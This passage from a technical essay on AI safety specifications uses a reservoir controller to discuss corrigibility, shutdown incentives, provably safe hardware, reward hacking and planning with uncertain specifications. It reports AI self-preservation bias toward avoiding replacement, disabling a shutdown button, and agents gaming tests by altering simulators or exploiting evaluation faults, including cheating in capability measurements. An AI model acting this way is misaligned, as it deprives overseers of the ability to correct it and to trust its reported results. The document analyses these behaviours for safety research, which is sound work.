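which requires the controller to be off within one step of any press. A controller that cuts the wire to the button meets this formula perfectly, because nobody can then press it. Soares and colleagues dealt with this in *Corrigibility* (2015), the paper that introduced the word "corrigible" for a system that accepts correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lists their requirements. The system must shut down when someone presses the button, must neither prevent nor cause the press, must pass these properties on to any new agents it creates, and must otherwise pursue its goal. They also wanted a tendency to repair the button if it breaks, as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes.

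Soares and colleagues found it difficult to write a utility function that meets all these requirements. For example, suppose a year of normal operation is worth 100 to the controller, shutdown is worth nothing, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the operators will press the shutdown button. Cutting the button's wire raises the controller's expected utility from 90 to 100. If the designers award 120 for shutting down, the controller does best by provoking the operators into pressing the button. An award of exactly 100 removes both incentives, but the controller then has no reason to mend a broken wire. The designers must also recalculate the award whenever the utility the controller expects from continued operation changes.

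A newer approach ranks goals in strict order instead of adding them up. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) puts several goals about human control above the ordinary task and proves, for a single step, that the best policy leaves the predicted chance of a successful shutdown unchanged. The paper also proves that neither corrigibility nor net benefit to people implies the other. For example, a controller that floods the town at night, before anyone reaches the shutdown button, may never have resisted shutdown. Dalrymple and colleagues accordingly class the work of Soares and colleagues with work on properties that make a system safer without ensuring safety.

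Shutting down can also be dangerous. If the controller shuts down during a storm while the gates are closed, the town may flood. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* therefore requires compliance only in specified circumstances. It also drops the rule against causing shutdown requests, since a system about to cause a catastrophe ought to encourage people to stop it. Carey and Everitt added in 2023 that shutdown itself should do no harm and that the system should keep people informed enough to know when to ask for it. These changes bring the concept of harm back into a property that was supposed to avoid it. In the off-switch game, a simple model of a person and a machine, the machine defers because it is uncertain what the person wants.

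Safe behaviour during training does not establish that a system is safe. Orseau and Armstrong showed in 2016 that designers can make some learning algorithms so that repeated interruptions don't distort what the system learns. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that this guarantee holds for particular algorithms and only in the limit of endless learning. It adds that no result yet shows whether training a system to defer makes its deference more stable over time.

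Tests of language models suggest that the requirement is needed. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a model the same decision in two roles, as a system facing replacement and as the candidate to replace it. An unbiased model would recommend the same choice in both. Biased models invented costs of switching when they faced replacement and dismissed the same costs when they were the candidate, especially when the replacement was less than 2 per cent better.

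### Devices that cannot do particular things

The simplest substitutes for harm apply to machines rather than to AI systems. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose hardware that checks a formal rule before it acts, with a proof that its design prevents it from acting otherwise. Their examples include processors that run only inside a permitted area, AI programs with an expiry date, and computers that nobody can log in to without valid credentials. They argue that work on provable safety needn't wait for a definition of "don't harm humans", because rules like these are easy to write and already valuable.

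A DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make listed pathogens would obey

□ (made(x) → x is not on the list)

This rule doesn't cover unlisted pathogens, including new ones designed by an AI system, or synthesisers without the hardware. Someone might also order harmless-looking fragments and join them in a laboratory. Omohundro's gatekeeper allows only sequences on an approved list, so it would block a new pathogen.

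Tegmark and Omohundro want checks on more than the synthesiser. They discuss a scenario in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it, spread it with drones and then use automated accounts for propaganda. They want a separate check at each stage, from the design program to the drones. Some of those checks are simple rules, but the design program's molecules would have to be "provably safe for humans", and proving that again requires a definition of harm and a model of the human body.

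A proof about a device also covers only the device as designed. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack on a chip in which a hidden component slowly charges up when a rare instruction runs, then opens a back door. They list open problems, including how to prove that a device detects every possible kind of tampering and how to trust a sensor that someone may have hacked. A geofence, for example, depends on an accurate position sensor. An intruder can also disable a device that destroys its own keys when it detects an intrusion.

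They suggest a similar kill switch for AI systems. The hardware would need a steady supply of digital tokens that soon expire, and the issuer could stop every dependent system by ending the supply. This does not rely on the AI system's goals, so it avoids the difficulties with utility functions. For the reservoir, it would work best with gates that fall back to a safe setting when the tokens stop, because the supply could be interrupted during a storm.

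## What optimisation does to an imperfect specification

A limit on the river gauge, a penalty for side effects and a list of permitted DNA sequences are all proxies, which designers can measure and use in place of the thing that matters. A proxy can be right in almost every ordinary case and still fail badly once a system searches for the plan that scores best. This is Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975.

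### Searching among the plans that pass

Suppose 1,000 plans for running the reservoir this winter pass the verifier's check, but 10 of them would flood homes. If the town picked a plan at random, it would run a 1 per cent risk of flooding homes. But if the 10 unsafe plans also deliver the most water, a planner that compares all 1,000 and picks the one that delivers the most will pick an unsafe plan every time.

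A planner that compares only some of the plans falls in between:

| Plans compared | Chance that the chosen plan floods homes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 per cent |
| 10 | 10 per cent |
| 100 | 65 per cent |
| 500 | 99.9 per cent |
| 1,000 | 100 per cent |

The specification is the same in every row. Sampling wouldn't reliably expose the fault, because an inspector who studied 50 randomly chosen passing plans would have about a 60 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong.

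These figures hold only if the unsafe plans deliver the most water. If deliveries were unrelated to safety, the risk would be 1 per cent however many plans the planner compared. But plans that skip a precaution usually deliver more. The network trained on insurance claims, for example, missed floods during a thaw. The plans that benefit from this mistake keep the reservoir nearly full in late winter, which leaves more water to deliver in summer. The planner can choose these plans even if it has no goal of causing a flood and no information that the label is wrong.

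### Objectives that leave something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of this for objectives that omit something people care about. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world and always prefers more of each. The features compete for limited resources, so beyond some point a robot can raise one only by lowering another. Each feature also has a minimum value. The person gives the robot an objective that includes only some of the features, and the robot improves its score for as long as it can.

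Their first theorem states that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its minimum there. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a feature the specification includes, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a system that recommends online content, but the same arithmetic applies to a reservoir. Suppose the town scores water deliveries, electricity, room for storm water and the health of the river, and values the sum of the four scores. No score can fall below zero, and the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. The controller's objective includes only deliveries and electricity.

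| | Deliveries | Electricity | Storm room | River | Controller's score | Town's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Later | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later still | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Early in the optimisation, the controller's score and the town's total both rise. Later, the total begins to fall while the score keeps rising.

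Here the loss stops at 14.1 because nothing can go below zero. The second theorem gives the condition under which the loss has no such floor. For any level of well-being *u*, however low, the robot eventually pushes the person below *u* if at least one omitted feature can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete objective exactly when, for each *u*, the set of possible states with well-being of at least *u* is *compact*, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, a big enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad. The proof starts from the state the robot scores highest among those with well-being of at least *u*. From there the robot can take a little more from the omitted feature and increase its score, so its highest-scoring states all lie below *u*.

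These proofs depend mainly on competition for resources. Competition is strong in a reservoir system because the same water can't be in the river, in the pipes and behind the dam at once. Optimisation would be much less likely to harm an omitted feature if preserving it took no resources from the specified ones.

### When one reward can be gamed against another

A designer might hope to find a simplified objective that is safe to pursue even though it leaves things out. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made that hope precise. They call two reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

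J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected totals under each reward. In other words, moving from π to π′ improves one and worsens the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, and improving it can never make the true reward worse.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" illustrates hackable proxies with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room equally. If she rewards the robot only for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable as long as the robot's only choice is which rooms to clean. If she rewards it only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which she would prefer.

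Even the first proxy fails once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the kitchen every day and the attic nine days in ten. It earns 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on what the owner values. Another policy cleans only the attic, every day, and earns 1 on both. The proxy ranks the second policy higher, although the owner values the first more.

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, or the reverse. They proved that if the available policies include all small variations on some policy, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks all the policies the same way as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards is constant on them. The proof is short when a policy may also depend on the past. The best and worst policies can be mixed by following the best with some probability and the worst otherwise. Any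 other policy is worth the same as some mixture under the proxy, and the same as some mixture under the true reward. If those are different mixtures, one halfway between them scores higher than the policy under one reward and lower under the other, so the proxy is hackable. If they are always the same mixture, the two rewards rank every policy identically.

Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy doesn't help, because that set also contains small variations of its policies. But for any finite list of policies that don't all behave alike, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

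The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues say. It counts a pair of policies even if no training process would move from one to the other, so a hackable proxy may never cause trouble in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a less strict standard, which requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Reward hacking then means that optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy does. For the reservoir, the natural base policy is the old operating rule. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that the best policy for its repaired proxy earns at least as much true reward as the base policy.

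### Why the true reward rises and then falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the rise and fall of the true reward geometrically. It represents each policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Each policy is then a point in a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction in the same space. The angle between the proxy and the true reward measures how much the two rewards differ. Optimising the proxy moves the point in the proxy's direction until it meets a face, then slides it along that face.

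While the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees, the first stretch of optimisation improves both. Once the path reaches a face and has to turn, further gains in the proxy can lower the true reward. Suppose the proxy is the amount of water delivered, and the town values deliveries and storm room equally, so the angle is 45 degrees. The starting policy wastes water, so at first the controller can deliver more without using any storm room, and each extra unit adds one to both rewards. Once the waste is gone, each further unit delivered takes up two units of storm room, so the proxy rises by one and the town's reward falls by one.

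They derived a rule for stopping in time. The designers first choose θ, the largest angle they think possible between the proxy and the true reward. They stop optimising before the first step for which

(J(πᵢ₊₁) − J(πᵢ)) / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < sin θ · ‖R‖

The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of distance moved, where ηᵢ is the point for policy πᵢ and ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy vector. If the step makes an angle φ with the proxy, the left side equals cos φ · ‖R‖. Some true reward within an angle θ of the proxy decreases along that step exactly when φ + θ > 90°, or equivalently when cos φ < sin θ.

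In the reservoir example, with θ at 45 degrees, the threshold is 0.71. The first stretch gains 1 per unit of distance, so the controller continues. On the face, delivering one unit and losing two covers a distance of 2.24, which is a gain of 0.45 per unit of distance. This is below the threshold, so the controller stops. If each unit delivered had used only half a unit of storm room, the gain would have been 0.89 per unit of distance and the controller would rightly have continued. When the gain per unit of distance only shrinks as optimisation proceeds, the rule picks the point on the path with the best worst case.

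Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds with randomly drawn rewards, collecting 30,400 data points. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented this every time, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. It stops as soon as any reward within the angle θ would fall, even if the true reward would have kept rising. There is no guarantee if θ is set too small.

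Results for random rewards may not carry over to rewards that engineers design. Skalse and colleagues cite an experiment by Pan and others in which five of nine hand-made proxies led to reward hacking. Karwowski and colleagues cite a similar rise and fall in language models trained against a learned reward, where the fall was gentler when the reward model was larger or had more training data.

### How much a safe objective would have to contain

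Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how detailed an objective must be before a highly capable system can safely maximise it. The objectives they consider score only outcomes, not how the system brings them about. In their model, an agent that acts at random is harmless because it lacks the skill to cause anything extreme, but an agent that understands its environment and maximises an arbitrary score is catastrophic because nearly every outcome it might aim for is bad.

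Their main theorem gives a lower bound on how much information about people's preferences a safe objective must carry. Roughly, it is

(1 / p) × (bits needed to pick out a safe outcome)

where p is the highest chance, for any one outcome, that a capable agent could bring it about. Since a particular safe outcome may turn out to be impossible, the objective has to identify about 1/p of them.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that the total could reach millions or billions of terabytes for a software agent, but this depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, picking one out takes about ten bits, and doing so for a billion alternatives takes little more than a gigabyte, which is no obstacle. Their figure requires safe outcomes to be astronomically rarer. That may be true if an "outcome" is a complete record of everything the software will ever encounter, since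 nearly all conceivable records are nonsense.

The theorem also assumes that learning whether one outcome is good gives no information about any other, although floods of 40 and 41 centimetres are about equally bad. An extension allows groups of similar outcomes, and the bound remains just as large if the outcomes in a group are either all achievable or all out of reach. The theorem is best read as a warning about objectives fixed in advance and pursued without limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach a similar view, and show that people can keep gaining if they revise the objective often enough and the robot changes the world slowly enough for them to keep up.

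### From a reward to a constraint

These theorems all concern a reward that a system maximises. A safety specification usually sets a pass mark instead, which does not by itself push a planner towards the specification's errors. A controller that only had to pass could take any of the 1,000 plans, and would flood homes 1 per cent of the time.

In the opening example, the verifier's check was a constraint throughout. But the town bought the controller to deliver water, so the controller searches the plans that pass for the one that delivers most. That goal brings back the optimisation pressure on the specification.

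Constraints have an important advantage over rewards because only one kind of error in a constraint is dangerous. A system that maximises a reward can go wrong wherever the reward ranks two policies in the wrong order. A constraint that wrongly rejects 500 safe plans wastes water but does not cause a flood, whereas wrongly passing a single unsafe plan may be enough to flood the town if the planner finds it. Designers who are unsure where to set a constraint should therefore err on the side of rejecting plans, even if that means more mistakes in total. The limits on daily release and storage were conservative in this sense, so no unsafe plan passes as long as their assumptions about inflow hold.

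Much of the argument about omitted features also applies to constraints. If the engineers require storm room to stay at 4 or above, the controller lowers it to exactly 4 and still lowers the river to 0, and the town's total ends at 17.0 instead of 14.1. If both must stay at 4 or above, the total ends at 19.7. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot keeps every omitted feature at its starting value, then, with a suitable proxy, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain for the person. In the reservoir example, this would fix storm room and the river at 7, leave the controller nothing to improve, and hold the total at 16. The guarantee also requires the robot to avoid changing many features that nobody has written down.

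The theorem of Skalse and colleagues also applies under a constraint, although they did not state it for constraints. If a policy passes with some margin to spare, then in their setting all small variations on it also pass, which meets the theorem's condition. Among the passing policies, "deliver as much water as possible" is therefore still hackable with respect to everything the town wants, unless the two objectives rank those policies identically or one of them ranks them all equally. If the constraint is sound, the town loses only things that the constraint did not need to protect, but if it is faulty, the town may lose homes. The exception for finite lists also applies, so a town has a real defence if its engineers audit ten complete operating plans and the controller can choose only among those.

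In the geometric picture, a limit on an expected total, such as flooded days per century, adds another flat face to the solid. The stopping rule still works, but the path can now also turn at the new face in a direction that lowers the true reward.

Marklund and colleagues' result covers a ban on certain outcomes, because a designer can express the ban as a very low reward. It does not cover rules about actions, which they contrast with objectives that score outcomes. "Never release more than 6 million cubic metres in a day" is a rule about actions, and a planner can't satisfy it by finding an unexpected route to a permitted outcome. The designers still have to show that following the rule protects people from flooding.

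In one of their examples, a software agent for an electricity company earns reward for causing few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. A reservoir controller that could edit its own world model could get unsafe actions past its verifier in the same way, so it must have no means of changing the model, the specification or the verifier.

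Designers can also limit the search. Suppose the planner picks at random from the 100 passing plans that deliver most. Even if all 10 unsafe plans are among them, the risk is 10 per cent, and choosing from the best 500 reduces it to 2 per cent. Jessica Taylor proposed a system of this kind, called a *quantilizer*, in 2016. In general, choosing at random from the best fraction *q* multiplies the risk of a purely random choice by at most 1/*q*, so a town that wants a risk of 1 in 100,000 would need the random choice to be very safe already. But Marklund and colleagues proved that, even if objectives can carry very little information, some objective pursued with a modest degree of optimisation does better than the status quo, provided that some of the policies available at the start are better than others.

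### Systems that meet the letter of a task

Software engineering provides the best current evidence of how often AI systems exploit gaps in a specification, because developers routinely let a coding agent work until its program passes a set of tests. Those tests are a partial specification, and researchers can check afterwards whether the program does what the user asked for. When the system exploits a gap in the tests to pass them without doing what the user asked, researchers call it *specification gaming* or reward hacking.

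*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a written description of a program and a set of visible tests, each of which checks features in isolation. A hidden set of tests combines the same features the way a real user would. Reward hacking is measured as the difference between the two pass rates. Every leading agent passed essentially all of the visible tests, yet the gap persisted, and it was larger for smaller models. The measure assumes that an honest agent would pass both sets. A weak agent might build each feature properly but fail to make them work together, so part of the gap for smaller models may reflect lack of skill.

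*EvilGenie* (2025) compares 145 programming problems that have clear requirements with 9 that are ambiguous. All the models gamed the ambiguous problems far more often. Nine problems are too few to estimate rates precisely, but the difference suggests that vague wording encourages gaming. The study found no significant trend in gaming over time. Models that solved more problems generally gamed less, but the study couldn't rule out that gaming had moved to harder tasks.

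The most striking case concerns a measurement of capability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's *50 per cent time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the estimate uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with the same software. It defines cheating as scoring better by exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted those runs:

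| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, for the same model and the same runs. Excluding the runs with cheating also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate has such a wide interval. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

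METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate doesn't depend on the model alone. In METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), some runs on long tasks that had looked successful turned out to involve cheating. A pass rate that nobody has checked for cheating may therefore overstate what a system can do, especially on long tasks, which are the hardest for people to review.

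METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR would worry more if later models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A lower rate of detected gaming could mean that developers had closed the gaps in their specifications, or that the systems had found gaps that monitoring missed.

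## What it means to satisfy a distribution over specifications

Designers who can't tell which of several specifications is right can keep them all and give each a *weight*, the probability that it is right. The town council, the farmers and the river ecologists have each drafted a requirement for the reservoir over the coming year.

| Candidate | Requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A (council) | No flooded homes | 0.6 |
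| B (farmers) | No flooded homes or fields | 0.3 |
| C (ecologists) | No flooded homes and no dry river | 0.1 |

The engineers propose three plans. Plan P keeps the reservoir low, which leaves plenty of room for storms but too little water for a dry summer. Plan T keeps it full, so the river never runs dry, but a great storm spills over the dam and floods homes and fields together. Plan R is in between. The verifier calculates the chance that each plan breaks each candidate in one year:

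| Plan | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.4 |
| R | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| T | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

(These chances are far above the town's limit of 1 in 100,000, to keep the arithmetic readable.)

A single year on the river either satisfies a formula or violates it. With three weighted formulas, the same year can satisfy A and B but violate C. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a guarantee to refer to a distribution over specifications, but the designers must first decide what it means to satisfy one.

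### Four criteria and the worst case

*Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2019) sets out four possible criteria for satisfying a distribution over specifications, for robots whose task is not specified exactly. Let s(τ, φ) be 1 if the trajectory τ satisfies the formula φ and −1 otherwise, and let wᵢ be the weight of candidate formula φᵢ. Each criterion gives a trajectory a score J(τ), and the robot looks for the policy with the highest expected score.

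*Most likely* counts only φ*, the candidate with the largest weight:

J(τ) = s(τ, φ*)

*Maximum coverage* counts the candidates that the trajectory satisfies, whatever their weights:

J(τ) = Σᵢ s(τ, φᵢ)

*Minimum regret* counts every candidate in proportion to its weight:

J(τ) = Σᵢ wᵢ · s(τ, φᵢ)

*Chance constrained* leaves out the least likely candidates. The designers choose a number δ, take candidates in order from the most likely down until the weights add up to at least 1 − δ, and ignore the rest:

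J(τ) = Σ wᵢ · s(τ, φᵢ), over the candidates they kept

If a plan breaks a candidate with probability v, the average of s is (1 − v) − v = 1 − 2v. So the plan with the highest expected score has the lowest total violation probability, with each candidate's probability multiplied by its weight if the criterion uses weights.

Minimizing expected regret gives the same plan as maximizing expected satisfaction. A plan's *regret* under a candidate specification is its violation probability minus the lowest violation probability that any available plan achieves. That minimum doesn't depend on which plan the town chooses, so the plan with the lowest expected violation probability also has the lowest expected regret.

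If nobody can defend a set of weights (Knightian uncertainty), the designers can judge each plan by its worst case, the highest violation probability under any candidate specification. Verifiers already treat uncertainty about the world the same way. For example, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, compute the best policy for one formula when some actions have a set of possible outcomes without probabilities. The reservoir's designers could judge each plan by the worst combination of pumping rate and candidate.

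The five criteria give three different answers for the reservoir. Lower figures are better.

| Criterion | P | R | T | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.02 | P |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 0.0012 | 0.0084 | 0.018 | P |
| Maximum coverage | 0.403 | 0.054 | 0.06 | R |
| Minimum regret (expectation) | 0.0412 | 0.0114 | 0.02 | R |
| Worst case | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.02 | T |

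With δ at 0.1, A and B together have a weight of exactly 0.9, so satisfying them meets the chance constraint even if C is violated and the river runs dry two years in five.

The worst-case criterion has a different drawback. It selects T, which floods homes in 2 per cent of years, twenty times as often as P, even though all three candidates forbid flooded homes. T wins because its highest figure is slightly lower than R's, and the criterion does not count how much better R is under the other candidates.

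Once the designers have chosen a criterion, they have a single specification again in the form that Dalrymple and colleagues define. If ψᵢ(π, m) is the probability that policy π satisfies candidate i under world model m, the expectation and the worst case are

ψ(π, m) = Σᵢ wᵢ · ψᵢ(π, m)

ψ(π, m) = minᵢ ψᵢ(π, m)

A verifier can compare either number with a pass mark. If exactly one candidate is right and the weights are sound, the expectation is also the probability, 98.86 per cent, that R satisfies the right one.

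### Pass marks

The criteria rank plans, but the town also needs a rule for rejecting them. If the town requires a violation probability below 1 per cent under every candidate, no plan passes. P fails under C, R fails under B and C, and T fails under all three. R would also fail a 1 per cent limit on the expected violation probability, though only by 0.14 percentage points.

The town could instead ask to be 90 per cent sure that the violation probability is below 1 per cent. P then passes, since A and B carry 90 per cent of the weight and P is well below the limit under both. Like an ordinary engineering requirement, this test combines a probability with a level of confidence, but it places no limit on the violation probability in the remaining 10 per cent. P would pass whether its violation probability under C were 0.011 or 0.4.

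The best choice also depends on how long the guarantee must hold. Over one year, R has the lowest expected violation. If each candidate must hold for twenty years, and the years are independent, P is best, with an expected violation of 0.124, compared with 0.192 for R and 0.332 for T. Good and bad weather partly cancel out over the years, but if C is the right candidate, it is right every year. Under C, P is almost certain to let the river run dry at least once in twenty years, and further dry years don't increase the violation. Designers who care how often the river runs dry should therefore limit the risk in each year separately.

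### A robot that sets a table

Shah and colleagues tested their criteria on a robot arm that sets a table with eight objects. The dinner plate, the small plate and the bowl go in a stack, so the robot has to place them in that order. The other five can go down at any time, which leaves 6,720 valid orders. The robot had candidate formulas inferred from 30 human demonstrations. There were 25 of them, and the true specification was only the fourth most likely. (The researchers' earlier poster, *Notions of Safety with Uncertain Specifications* (Shah and Shah, 2019), ranks it third.)

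To plan for all 25 formulas at once, the robot has to keep track of what each one still requires. As a simpler example with two candidates, suppose the probability is 0.7 that the reservoir's operators only have to test the gates this season, and 0.3 that they must inspect the spillway first. Both candidates forbid flooding. Each becomes a small state machine whose states record what remains to be done, and the planner runs the two machines side by side. If the operators test the gates without an inspection, the score under minimum regret is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If they inspect and then test, it is 1, and if they cause a flood, it is −1. The machines have three and four states, so there are twelve combinations, but only five can occur, because no one can satisfy the stricter candidate and break the looser one.

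The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of formulas. The 25 table-setting formulas needed 3,025 states, or 774,400 when combined with the 256 possible arrangements of objects on the table. This growth affects planning more than checking, because a verifier can calculate a finished plan's expected satisfaction by checking each candidate separately and adding up the weighted results.

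Shah and colleagues trained a policy for each of four settings and ran each policy 20,000 times in simulation.

| Criterion | Formulas used | States to track | Different orders produced | Runs that broke the true constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 1,962 | 3 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 4,253 | 5 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 4,882 | 13 |
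| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 10,215 | 10,080 |

The most likely formula lacked one of the ordering constraints, and the robot following it broke the true specification in about half the runs, as it would if it left the order of two objects to chance. On the real arm, this policy failed in 8 of 20 runs and the others never failed. It produced 10,215 different orders, but at least 3,495 of them were wrong, since only 6,720 orders are valid.

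Shah and colleagues describe a trade-off between risk, variety and computation. Minimum regret was the safest and least varied, because the robot tried to satisfy every candidate formula at once, including requirements that weren't in the true specification. If their paper's ranking is right, the policy with δ at 0.3 never used the true formula and still broke it only 13 times, presumably because the three formulas it used together contained the right ordering constraints.

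The test favoured this approach because all 25 candidates came from demonstrations of the same correct behaviour, so a careful robot could satisfy most or all of them together. The reservoir's candidates, by contrast, compete for the same water. The researchers showed the effect of such conflict in a toy world with three conflicting formulas, weighted 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8. The robot could satisfy either the two unlikely formulas together or the likely one alone. It chose the two unlikely ones under maximum coverage and the likely one under minimum regret.

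Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020) later pointed out in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* that trying to satisfy many candidate specifications can over-constrain a task. When a teacher is available, their robot instead performs the sequence whose acceptability is most uncertain, then uses the teacher's verdict to update the weights on the candidates.

A distribution can also arise when the instruction itself is clear. *Reinforcement Learning of Action and Query Policies with LTL Instructions* (2023) deals with a robot that isn't sure which events have already happened. Suppose the instruction is "sound the sirens, then open the gates", and the operators are 80 per cent sure that the sirens have sounded. The remaining task is then "open the gates" with weight 0.8 and the full instruction with weight 0.2.

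### Candidates that are unlikely but grave

Philosophers have debated a similar choice under the name *moral uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about which moral theory is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the usual objection to following the most probable theory, a rule known as "My Favourite Theory". If you think it 49 per cent likely that the animals of some species matter morally, the rule lets you do them massive harm to benefit one person slightly, which seems reckless. Ignoring C, the ecologists' candidate, is reckless in the same way, though its weight is much lower than 49 per cent.

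Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, replies that this objection assumes that stakes can be compared across theories. He then makes an objection that doesn't need this assumption and that also applies to specifications. Suppose two candidate specifications each have a weight of 0.5, and a public hearing will soon raise one of them to 0.6 and lower the other to 0.4. After the hearing, the engineers choose between two plans. The first plan has a 0.5 per cent probability of breaking the newly favoured candidate and a 0.9 per cent probability of breaking the other. The second has a 0.6 per cent probability of breaking each candidate.

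Engineers who follow the most likely candidate will choose the first plan, whatever the hearing's outcome. But the hearing favours the right candidate only 60 per cent of the time. Whichever candidate is right, the chance of breaking it is therefore

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66 per cent

The engineers would have done better under both candidates by always choosing the alternative. (The example requires the hearing's outcome to determine which pair of plans the engineers face. Gustafsson concedes that this condition is strange and gives a more complex case without it.) Minimising the expected violation avoids this problem because, after either outcome, the alternative has the lower expected violation, 0.6 per cent against 0.66 per cent.

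A chance constraint ignores less, but it can still ignore specifications with a total probability of up to δ. Shah and colleagues recommend it for saving computation when a few formulas are likely and many are unlikely. For a town that accepts a yearly flood risk of 1 in 100,000, a δ of 0.1 lets the designers discard the right specification with a probability 10,000 times as high. If the town applies its limit to the expected violation instead, a candidate with a weight of 0.0001 still matters, because a plan that violates it more than a tenth of the time exceeds the limit.

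Systems that translate English instructions into temporal logic often avoid the question by settling on one formula. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) uses a second language model when the first model's output is too uncertain, and asks the user if necessary. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) accepts a translation or abstains, and bounds the rate at which it accepts incorrect formulas. This is a better safeguard than taking the most likely formula, but it doesn't limit the damage an incorrect formula can cause. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) keeps the ambiguity by producing a scored list of candidate formulas, but leaves planning with such a list to future work.

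### The same demand written twice

Some criteria give a different answer when someone merely rewrites the list of candidates. Suppose the ecologists submit two versions of C that differ only in how many centimetres of water count as a dry river, and each plan's violation probability is practically the same under both. Under maximum coverage, the totals become 0.803 for P, 0.084 for R and 0.08 for T, so the best plan changes from R to T. Any group could gain influence by submitting its draft several times. This is awkward because Shah and colleagues recommend coverage when different experts supply the formulas.

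Chance constraints are also sensitive to wording. Suppose the council writes A in ten versions, each with a weight of 0.06. C, at 0.1, is now more likely than any single version of A, so the engineers with δ = 0.1 keep C and drop one version of A instead. The best plan changes from P to R, although nobody's opinion about the river has changed.

The most likely candidate can change in the same way. If the drafters split A and B finely enough, C becomes the most likely candidate, even though the other drafts together still have 90 per cent of the weight. Philosophers have raised this problem with My Favourite Theory. Gustafsson answers that if some theories belong together, there must be a principle for grouping them, and one can apply it before picking the most likely one. Designers could similarly group formulas whose violation probabilities are nearly equal for every plan under consideration,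 though they would have to choose what counts as nearly equal.

Listing a specification in several equivalent versions doesn't change the expected violation as long as the versions share the original weight. If C's weight of 0.1 is split into two weights of 0.05, R's expected violation is still 0.0114. If designers instead give every formula on the list the same weight, adding versions can change the expectation. The worst case stays the same under either weighting, because repeating a candidate doesn't change the highest violation.

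### Is a dry river as bad as a flooded home?

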